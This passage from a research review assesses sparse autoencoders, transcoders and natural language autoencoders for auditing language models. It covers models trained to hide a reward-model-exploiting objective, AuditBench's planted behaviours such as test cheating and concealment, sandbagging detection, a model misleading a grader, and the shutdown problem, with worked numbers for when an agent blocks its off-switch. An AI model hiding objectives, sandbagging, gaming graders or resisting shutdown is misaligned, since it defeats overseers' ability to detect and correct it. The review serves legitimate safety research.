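After the game, Marks and colleagues tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. They compared texts with a small, freely available model and used Team 1's prompt as the query. An invented document ranked 20th, whereas finding one by reading the data at random would take about 10,000 documents on average. A search could have replaced the SAE for the prompts that led Teams 1 and 2 to the invented documents.

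The search model had no access to the audited model, so its success cannot have come from anything hidden in the audited model's activations. The SAE might therefore have done no more than match one text about badly behaved AI with another. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), says the researchers were at first "astonished" by the SAE's success and only later realised that this simpler explanation was possible.

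Questioning the model worked too, even though it had been trained to conceal its objective. With Team 3's pre-filled opening, 11% of the answers mentioned reward models or the feedback process, and another 23% mentioned AI training in some other way. When Marks and colleagues gave the model plain text to continue, outside any conversation, 11.4% of the continuations revealed crucial information about the biases. They warn that these methods may fail on models that are better at hiding information, and may have worked so well here only because the model was trained on explicit statements of its objective.

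The SAE did better than search in some cases. If an auditor wants to know why an omelette recipe contains chocolate, using the recipe as a search query brings up more recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model bias as well as those for cooking. In an exchange about wedding rings where the model needlessly added the atomic number of gold, a reward-model bias feature ranked 18th out of a million. Two of these features were active at the marker that opens the model's turn in more than 90% of a hundred ordinary conversations, so an auditor can find them even without an example of bad behaviour. Searching for the marker itself would not help, because it appears in every conversation.

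The researchers could also test whether a feature contributed to the behaviour by raising or lowering its value and measuring the effect on the text. Strong interventions singled out the bias features, but increasing one sometimes made the biased text less likely, which nobody could explain. The researchers therefore ranked features by the size of the effect, ignoring its direction, and were unsure whether the same settings would work on another model.

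This is the best evidence in the study that SAEs reveal something a text search can't. But it comes from people who already knew the answer. They used an SAE they had trained after the game because it gave cleaner features than the teams' SAEs, and they thought to look at the turn marker only after noticing a bias feature there. A blind auditor might have overlooked the 18th feature in a list about wedding rings. Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can "in principle" provide real value for audits, and that only further blind experiments could show whether it does in practice.

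### Discovery and detection

Peng and colleagues offer a general reason to expect SAEs to do better in audits than in the probing and steering tests. They divide tasks by whether a concept is the input or the output. The concept is an input when a researcher asks whether a text mentions dogs or tells a model to be more sycophantic, and the output when a researcher asks which concepts predict how many people will click on a headline. The answer might be a familiar concept such as surprise, but the researcher could not have known in advance that it was the answer.

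Ordinary probes usually detect a known concept better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when good labels are available, but SAEs can be better at discovering unknown concepts. Training a probe requires labels, and researchers can't label examples of a concept they haven't identified. An SAE still gives them a list of candidates, which they can rank by how well each predicts an outcome such as clicks on headlines. Peng and colleagues cite work that used this method to find predictors of engagement with headlines and of partisanship in speeches to the US Congress. They also cite studies of what a language model represents while it adds numbers or completes a poem.

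The argument succeeds against anyone who concludes from the probing results that SAEs are useless, because those results leave open whether SAEs help with discovery. But it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Peng and colleagues observe that the baselines in those tests are "less equipped" to list unknown concepts. That is true of probes, but nobody would conduct an audit with probes alone. For discovery, the relevant baselines are searching the training data, grouping it by topic, pre-filling the model's answers, and having another language model read transcripts and suggest explanations. Team 1 made the kind of discovery the argument predicts, but an alternative requiring fewer resources would also have worked.

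Another limit is that an SAE can reveal only concepts for which it has learned features, and those features depend on its training text. In the auditing game, that text included the invented documents.

### Audits without the telltale documents

In July 2025 Bricken, Wang and colleagues, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, introduced agents (language models equipped with tools) that could play the auditing game on their own, so researchers could replay it many times and vary the tools. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents.

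Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found much the same in a new series of replays, with a different agent and an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE did not reliably raise the agent's success rate, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. An agent could see symptoms in the SAE's features and still miss their cause. For example, the SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected the chocolate to the other symptoms.

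This is a serious limitation because in a real audit there may be no document that states what is wrong with the model, and if there is one, a search may find it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search only the sample that contained the invented documents, the agents often queried "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford study almost at once.

An open version of the model gives a more hopeful result. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, but replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Like the original, the new model generalised to biases held back from training, but it was better at concealment. Asking it to play the user, or to continue a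 plain text about a misbehaving assistant, yielded almost no confessions, though both techniques had worked on the original.

They then applied a publicly available SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on ordinary Llama activations, without the invented documents. They looked at the twenty features most active at the marker that opens the model's turn. One was active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal points, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. So an SAE can capture a link between these behaviours even if it wasn't trained on the documents that caused them.

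An auditor might not have recognised the link. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and to some text about machine learning, so an auditor would have learned little from a label based on ordinary text. The researchers recognised the feature's significance because they had the list of biases, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team without the list. They did not run an auditing game on the new model.

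### AuditBench

All of these results concern a single planted objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russian geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which was considerably more effective.

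The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and had at most one extra tool in each condition. After investigating, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. There were sixteen runs for each combination of target and tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's responses. With these tools, the success rate was 58.0% when the prompts were plain texts for the target to continue, 53.2% when the target wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when the target's answers were pre-filled. None of these methods uses the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target.

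The SAE did succeed on one target, where it added a lot of value over chat alone but none over the best alternative. The target expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. This is discovery in the sense of Peng and colleagues. But the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about activations in English, and in 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools.

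In another case, the agent failed to use good evidence from the SAE. The model being audited cheated on programming problems, and its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can find relevant evidence without improving the audit, because the agent rarely uses the tool, chases false leads, or fails to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. A more capable agent might do better with the same features, so the poor result for SAEs may be partly due to Haiku 4.5.

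AuditBench's SAE tool was also limited. It used a publicly available SAE and showed the features active on fifty generic prompts, filtered to remove incoherent results. In the most promising use of an SAE in the original game, the researchers instead looked at the features active during a suspicious answer. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that a general readout of SAE features adds little for an automated auditor, but weaker evidence about whether an SAE helps an investigator examine a particular puzzling transcript.

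Other internal tools were also unreliable. On models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Nobody knows which of these artificial models most resembles a real model with a problem, so a favourable result on one type is weak evidence that a tool is useful.

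### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Anthropic was one of the two teams that introduced SAEs for language models, and it also produced or supported the auditing game, its replication and AuditBench. Much of the favourable evidence, and a good deal of the unfavourable evidence, therefore comes from a laboratory with a stake in the method. Marks and colleagues themselves ran the search comparison that weakened their most impressive result, but outsiders did not choose the targets, the SAEs or the examples.

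The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own auditing game, described in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, to study sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms in tests. One team trained five models. Some underperformed on certain evaluations and others were decoys, and either type could have distracting habits such as double negatives or sudden changes of language. A second team tried ten methods for telling which models were sandbagging, and on which evaluations.

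Reading transcripts and questioning the models had very little success, because the first team could train its models to imitate weaker ones closely. Linear probes helped in the first stage of the game. The first team then found distracting behaviours that triggered the probes on models that were not sandbagging, and the second team lost confidence in the probes. Overall, the institute judged probes and SAEs useful for identifying sandbagging but "fragile and easily confused".

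This result independently supports looking inside models, in a setting where questioning them failed. It is weaker evidence for SAEs in particular. The auditors knew they were looking for sandbagging, and probes usually do at least as well as SAEs at detecting a known concept. The institute assesses the two methods together, and its summary doesn't show that SAEs caught anything the probes had missed. Training was the most dependable remedy. Training on a single worked example from the evaluation in question restored a sandbagging model's full performance every time, but it also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart.

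### Natural language autoencoders and audits before release

Developers also use these tools on models they are about to release. Anthropic's 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview relied partly on a newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe.

Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. One modified copy of the audited model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces reconstruction error, as in an SAE, but that objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text before each activation, and they penalise the verbalizer for drifting too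 far from its initial style. Fully trained NLAs recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

NLAs appeal to auditors because there are no features to label. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA texts mentioned Russian well before the model switched to it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

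SAE features still played a part in these audits. In one test of Opus 4.6, the researchers posed a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged the model's calculating tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, a diagram of which SAE features influenced which others. The graph supported the explanation, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem and outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

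The audits based other conclusions on methods other than SAEs. In the audit of Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a script despite instructions not to, then added a variable stating that it had not used one. NLA texts described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's own output contained no such reasoning. For Opus 4.6, the researchers used directions computed from contrasting prompts to vary how strongly the model represented that it was in a test. The earlier checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had used a similar method, and SAEs had not improved on such a direction there.

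In these examples, NLAs now suggest what might be going on, the role Peng and colleagues propose for SAEs, while SAE features help to check the suggestions. NLAs have therefore only partly displaced SAEs, at least in the cases Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose to present. Their paper dates from May 2026, so we can't tell from it whether the same was true for later models such as Claude Mythos 5.2. One reason to keep SAEs is the amount of computation NLAs need. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, let alone for monitoring a model throughout its training.

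In the replayed auditing game, NLAs did better than SAEs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA and no training data uncovered the objective 12 to 15% of the time, against less than 3% for agents with other tools. This matters because no tool had reliably worked without the data before. But the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even with some help. The researchers applied the NLA at a depth where earlier work had already located a reward-model-bias feature, and the explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. The NLA also starts as a copy of the audited model, so its weights carry traces of the invented documents even though its own training data does not.

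### Whether a readable explanation is a true one

Anthropic's announcement presented natural language autoencoders (NLAs) as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the training instead rewards text from which a reconstructor can recover the activation. Suppose an explanation contains two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space, in which case the second goes unchecked. A false account of the activation's purpose would score equally well if its wording pointed to the same region.

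They contrast this with tests by intervention. If a researcher thinks a feature stands for Texas and replaces it with one for California, the model should name Sacramento as the state capital instead of Austin. A wrong explanation would fail that test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do carry out interventions, and they advise reading NLA texts for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is easiest to follow in the cases where it matters least, such as faulty training data, which researchers can find and inspect. For a production model that might be deceptive, nobody has the right answer to compare with.

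NLA texts suggest that Opus 4.6 often represents a situation as a test without saying so, and such texts become rarer when researchers make the prompts more realistic. We would expect this pattern if the model believed it was being tested, but also if the activation merely registered that the prompt looked artificial.

Experiments give the worry some support. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that in artificial settings where the truth was known exactly, verbalizers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that with more training, NLA texts become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that their own NLAs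 made false claims at a substantial but roughly constant rate. They had also found little sign of private codes, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction. The problem may vary with the model and training, which is a reason to test each NLA before trusting it.

The argument doesn't directly affect the auditing results, because the researchers knew the planted objective and could count how often agents found it, but it is relevant to what should replace SAEs. An SAE feature is a fixed, simple function of the activation. Its label may be wrong, but the feature can't generate a false account of the model's motives, as a verbalizer can. Using the two together, as in the test with the rigged tool, makes more sense than replacing SAEs with verbalizers.

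Neither has yet shown much added value on ordinary transcripts. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of unexpected behaviour by language models and tested explanations by editing the prompts and observing what changed. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

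## Attribution graphs built on sparse features

A list of active SAE features shows what a model represents at one point in its processing, but not what produced those features or what they affect later. An attribution graph adds these connections. Anthropic used one in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to investigate why the model had ignored a rigged calculating tool. If sparse features have value that the probing and steering tests missed, it may well be in these graphs, because those tests didn't measure how features work together.

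### How researchers build a graph

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each word separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. SAE features are hard to connect across an MLP layer because the layer is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are present.

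A transcoder gets round this. Like an SAE, it is a sparse dictionary, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE rebuilds an activation from itself. It can therefore stand in for the layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which a feature reads the running total at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If a(k) is the list of feature values at layer k, the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

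ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

where each W is a matrix of learned weights. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true output, with a penalty for using many features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active at each token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%.

Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged that chain into the first layer. But in the single-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and if the model does the same, the shorter graph doesn't show it.

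Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate "local" replacement for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) and the divisors that keep its activations to a standard scale, then hold both fixed in the replacement. At every layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's.

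The local replacement now gives exactly the original's output. That is no evidence for the features, because the error terms would guarantee a match however bad the features were. The purpose is to make the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product,

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the value of the source feature and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the direct routes from source to target. A target's input is the sum of the effects that reach it, apart from any constants.

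### A small graph with numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Here is a miniature graph for that prompt, with invented numbers. In the graph, "Austin" stands for the score the model gives that word.

| Source | Target | Value | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Error term | Texas | | | 1 |
| Texas | Austin | 4 | 1 | 4 |
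| Capital | Austin | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Dallas | Austin | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Error term | Austin | | | 1.5 |
| Punctuation | Austin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Texas feature receives 3 + 1 = 4, which is above its threshold, so its value is 4. Austin's score is 4 + 3 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 10.

The nodes that matter most are those with the largest total influence, summed over every path. Dallas supplies 10% of Austin's score directly. It also supplies three quarters of the input to Texas, which supplies 40% of the score, so the indirect path adds another 30% and Dallas has a total influence of 40%. The same sum for the two error terms is 15% + 10% = 25%, so the graph leaves a quarter of the score unexplained. Punctuation has a total influence of 5%, and pruning would remove it.

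Real graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers do this sum with matrices. They divide the absolute size of each effect by the total reaching its target and put the results in a matrix M. The influence along paths of every length is then M + M² + M³ + …, which equals (I − M)⁻¹ − I. They keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold.

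What remains is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers can test by editing features in that model. In the example, removing Dallas should lower the score by 1 directly and by 3 through Texas, leaving 6. But suppose the Texas feature needs an input of at least 2 to become active. Without Dallas it receives only 1, so it switches off and the score falls to 5. The graph describes effects in the original run, and an edited run can differ from them even in a model this simple.

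### Two cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made the real graph for the Dallas prompt. It contained both the two-step route through Texas and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger edit.

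The second case, which is more relevant to safety, concerns the model from Anthropic's auditing game. This model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder on it using ordinary text and the invented documents about the biases, but no conversations. One feature was active almost exclusively on text about the biases or the fictitious Oxford study. When they gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each as the user's turn in a conversation, the feature was active every time. When they presented the same texts without the conversation format, it was active only on a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems.

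The graphs linked this feature and several related ones to the behaviour. When the model was about to add an unwanted verse about its own poem, the conversation format activated the bias features. These combined with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. In an answer about law schools, the model told the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime in 42% of sampled continuations, and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

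This goes further than the SAE results from the auditing game, because it links the knowledge in the documents to particular sentences in the model's answers. But Lindsey and colleagues didn't discover the objective this way, since they already knew it and their transcoder was trained on the documents that described it. They also didn't compare the edits with a simpler method, such as subtracting a direction computed from contrasting prompts.

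### Three quarters of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes that each cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The estimate is their impression, based on their own standard for "satisfying", but few interpretability papers offer any such figure. *Circuit Tracing* also gives examples of failure, most with one of four causes.

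The first limitation is that attribution graphs don't explain how attention patterns form, because the method holds them fixed. When Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C, it chose B. The graph traced this choice to a feature marking the text after "(B)" as the correct answer, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happens in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graph is "essentially useless".

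Missing features also limit what the graphs can explain. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

A graph also shows only active features, but sometimes the model behaves as it does because a feature stayed inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher needs to know what kept those features inactive. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, so they already had a suspicion to follow up.

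The last cause is features that are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. Researchers therefore group related features by hand, and every simplified diagram in the two papers depends on their judgement about which ones belong together.

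### The same week as DeepMind's announcement

Anthropic published both papers on 27 March 2025, the same week that Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced they were deprioritising SAE research. Their assessment also covered the new method, as they wrote that SAE-based techniques, including transcoders, were "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon and plausibly never will be".

Smith and colleagues knew about the graphs. *Circuit Tracing* thanks Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and other members of the DeepMind team for comments on an early version, and Nanda had co-written a 2024 paper that used transcoders to trace circuits. Anthropic's researchers were also aware of the criticism, since they list poor results on classification and steering among the known limitations of SAEs. But Smith and colleagues' own experiments used SAE features to detect harmful requests, so their verdict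 on transcoders was a prediction based on flaws they expected the two methods to share.

The discussion that followed was more favourable to the graphs than the announcement was. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter responding to Marks liked that the circuit-tracing papers used features as a source of hypotheses and had given up the idea of a "true basis" for the model's concepts, but doubted that this would beat methods that need no access to the model's internals. Marks replied that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even a vague and approximate version should already be useful.

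Attribution graphs did not come after the criticism, so their existence does not show that the discounting went too far. To show that, they would have to have proved useful since. Outside groups could start testing their usefulness on 29 May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making graphs of openly available models.

### Graphs as error detectors

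Lindsey and colleagues suggested using attribution graphs to check a model's written reasoning. They asked Haiku to work out five times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute unaided, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had reached 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, so its written reasoning didn't describe how it got the answer.

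Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to automate such checks on Llama 3.1 8B. From each sentence of the model's reasoning, their detector picks a few words where the model was uncertain and where a substitute would change what follows. It traces a small graph for each sentence, compresses it into a list of numbers, and compares these with the model's average activations on the same sentence. A large mismatch counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, and the detector learns from labelled examples what a mismatch looks like.

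On all four test sets, the detector was more accurate than a language model that judged the reasoning from its text. It scored 69.0% against 52.9% on logic questions and 78.0% against 61.1% on questions about common misconceptions, and it led by about 3 points on mathematics and 8 on biology. On logic, however, it led by only 1.4 points on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. It also beat an earlier graph-based detector, which ran out of memory on two of the test sets.

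Shen and colleagues did not compare their detector with an ordinary linear probe. Half of the detector consists of averaged activations, so they could easily have trained a probe on those same numbers with the same labels. SAEs repeatedly failed to beat this baseline, and without it nobody can tell what the graphs contributed. Accuracy also depended on the subject. A detector trained on one set often kept most of its performance on another, but transfers to or from the mathematics set mostly lost more than half of it, as measured by F1. The labels are another weakness, because annotators assigned them from visible signs in the text. High accuracy therefore shows agreement with human readers, who could not see how the model reached its answer.

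*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of error. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model may still answer wrongly when the documents contain the right passage. The researchers made attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three question sets. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and denser connections, and depended less on any single node.

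A classifier trained on the graphs beat the model's own yes-or-no judgement of its answers by 11.5% on average. This comparison is also weak, because only the classifier had learned from labelled examples. Earlier work detects such problems from activations. Guo and colleagues criticise it for usually looking at a single layer, but they did not test against it. Their graphs also make little use of what is distinctive about sparse features. They added up the features at each word, so the nodes are words, and the classifier doesn't use the meaning of any feature.

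Attribution graphs did lead to a practical improvement. In the graphs of wrong answers, less influence flowed among the words of the question. An edit to the model therefore strengthened attention within the question, weakened early attention to the retrieved passages, and strengthened the link between question and answer in later layers. On 667 questions with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. Because the edit changes attention and not the features, the result supports using the graphs to find a problem but doesn't test the features. The comparison was with the unmodified model, so telling the model to reread the question might have helped as much.

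### An image generator and a fairer comparison

The best-controlled test of whether a graph adds anything comes from image generation. An image generator such as FLUX.1 turns random noise into a picture over several steps. In *DifFRACT* (June 2026), Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov trained transcoders on parts of the fast, four-step version of FLUX.1. The transcoders, which make it possible to trace connections, needed no more active features than SAEs to reach the same accuracy.

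The generator tends to draw a red stop sign when prompted for a white one. Mazur and colleagues made a graph for a feature that is active on red areas of the image and found that features on the words "stop sign" were increasing its activation. Suppressing the red feature together with three of those features usually produced the right colour. Editing three extra features might help regardless of which ones they are, so they also tried choosing the three in other ways. They generated 240 images from eight prompts for each method, and an annotator recorded the results without knowing which method had produced each image.

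| Choice of companion features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph produced the requested colour more often than co-activation, but the difference is not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage is that it ruined fewer images. Thirty of the roughly 33 images it ruined came from one prompt, a blue strawberry, where the features that carry redness may also make the object recognisable. On two other generators, the graph beat co-activation by 19 and 24 points at producing the requested colour and also ruined fewer images, though a single AI model judged those results.

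All the choices draw on the same dictionary of features, so the experiment isolates what the connections add to a list of features, which is mostly precision. The experiment doesn't show whether editing features is a good way to fix the colour. Rewording the prompt is the obvious alternative, and in language models prompting beat steering with features by a wide margin.

Mazur and colleagues also measured how much of each graph is made of features. When the target was a feature of the image, other features supplied 46% of its input after pruning, error terms 30% and the raw inputs 12%, with the rest lost to pruning and cut-offs. When the target was a feature of the text, other features supplied 84%. Each graph explains only one feature at one step, and the network's output also depends on 38 later blocks that the method doesn't cover.

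### Which doubts carry over

The strongest results against SAEs concern detecting concepts that someone has already named. They have little bearing on a graph that a researcher reads to form a hypothesis, since a probe doesn't show intermediate steps. But they apply directly when a graph is the input to a classifier. Shen and Guo use graphs this way without a comparison to a probe, which is a serious gap.

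Doubts about whether sparse features are real also apply to the graphs built on them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that partly random dictionaries score almost as well as trained ones on several standard measures. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights get interpretability scores close to those for properly trained models. A graph full of readable labels is therefore weak evidence that the model computes in the way the graph shows. Even good researchers also mislabel features. In a study of two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's response to every possible sum and found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from text examples alone. For example, they had thought a feature detected any sum ending in 5, when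 it was specific to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Editing the original model partly answers this doubt for the particular pathway a researcher tests. If the Texas features were an accident of training the transcoder, swapping them for California features should not make the model answer Sacramento. However, with attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost certain to appear because the graph and the edit use the same weights, so only effects further along and on the final output test the pathway. The researchers also usually edited whole groups of features, often pushed them to negative values because setting them to zero did too little, and chose the layer where the effect was largest. A direction found by a simpler method might pass the same test.

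More systematic checks gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for choosing what to investigate. They also made the same edits in the original model and in the local replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did not reduce the discrepancies and may have slightly increased them. In the addition study, suppressing the feature for the 6 in 36 + 59 led the model to answer 98, as though it had added 9 + 9 in the last column. Suppressing the 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

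The discounting of SAE features should lower confidence in an untested graph about as much as in an untested feature, but much less in a pathway whose predicted effects were confirmed by editing the original model. Edits can only test what a graph contains, so researchers have no candidate to edit if the relevant step lies in the attention patterns, an error term, or a refusal feature that never became active.

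## Utility indifference and how it failed in 2015

Unlike the experiments on sparse features, the argument against utility indifference is algebraic, so a reader can check every step. It is harder to judge how widely the argument applies, because the formula that failed in 2015 differs from the one Armstrong proposed in 2010.

### The shutdown problem

It is easy to write a simple program that stops when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues were concerned with an agent that could disable its shutdown code, guard the button, talk its operators out of pressing it, or build a second agent that has no button. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, and they chose shutdown as the crudest form of correction. They wanted a problem small enough to state exactly, and did not expect anyone to fit a real agent with such a button.

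In their version, the programmers have written two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is a first attempt at describing what they want, and it may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. The other, U_S, rewards a safe shutdown. The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
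3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues reject penalising deception and manipulation as a solution, because the agent would still want its programmers to believe something false and would therefore look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search would fail. Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't obviously help either. Suppose its goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and it has to learn what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

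The five requirements also assume that U_S is already given, but that function would be hard to write. If an agent halfway through a construction project stopped its machinery at once, it might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the site safely could keep part of the agent running for days.

### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and to pay a fixed reward R for shutting down if somebody does. Take again the agent that gets 100 for its task, has a 30% chance of being shut down and can block the button at a cost of 5. Suppose it can also behave alarmingly enough to raise the chance of a press to 90%, at the same cost to the task. The expected utilities are

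leave the button alone: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × R

block it: 95

provoke a press: 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × R

| Shutdown reward R | Leave alone | Block | Provoke | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | 95 | 54.5 | Block |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 99.5 | Leave alone |
| 150 | 115 | 95 | 144.5 | Provoke |

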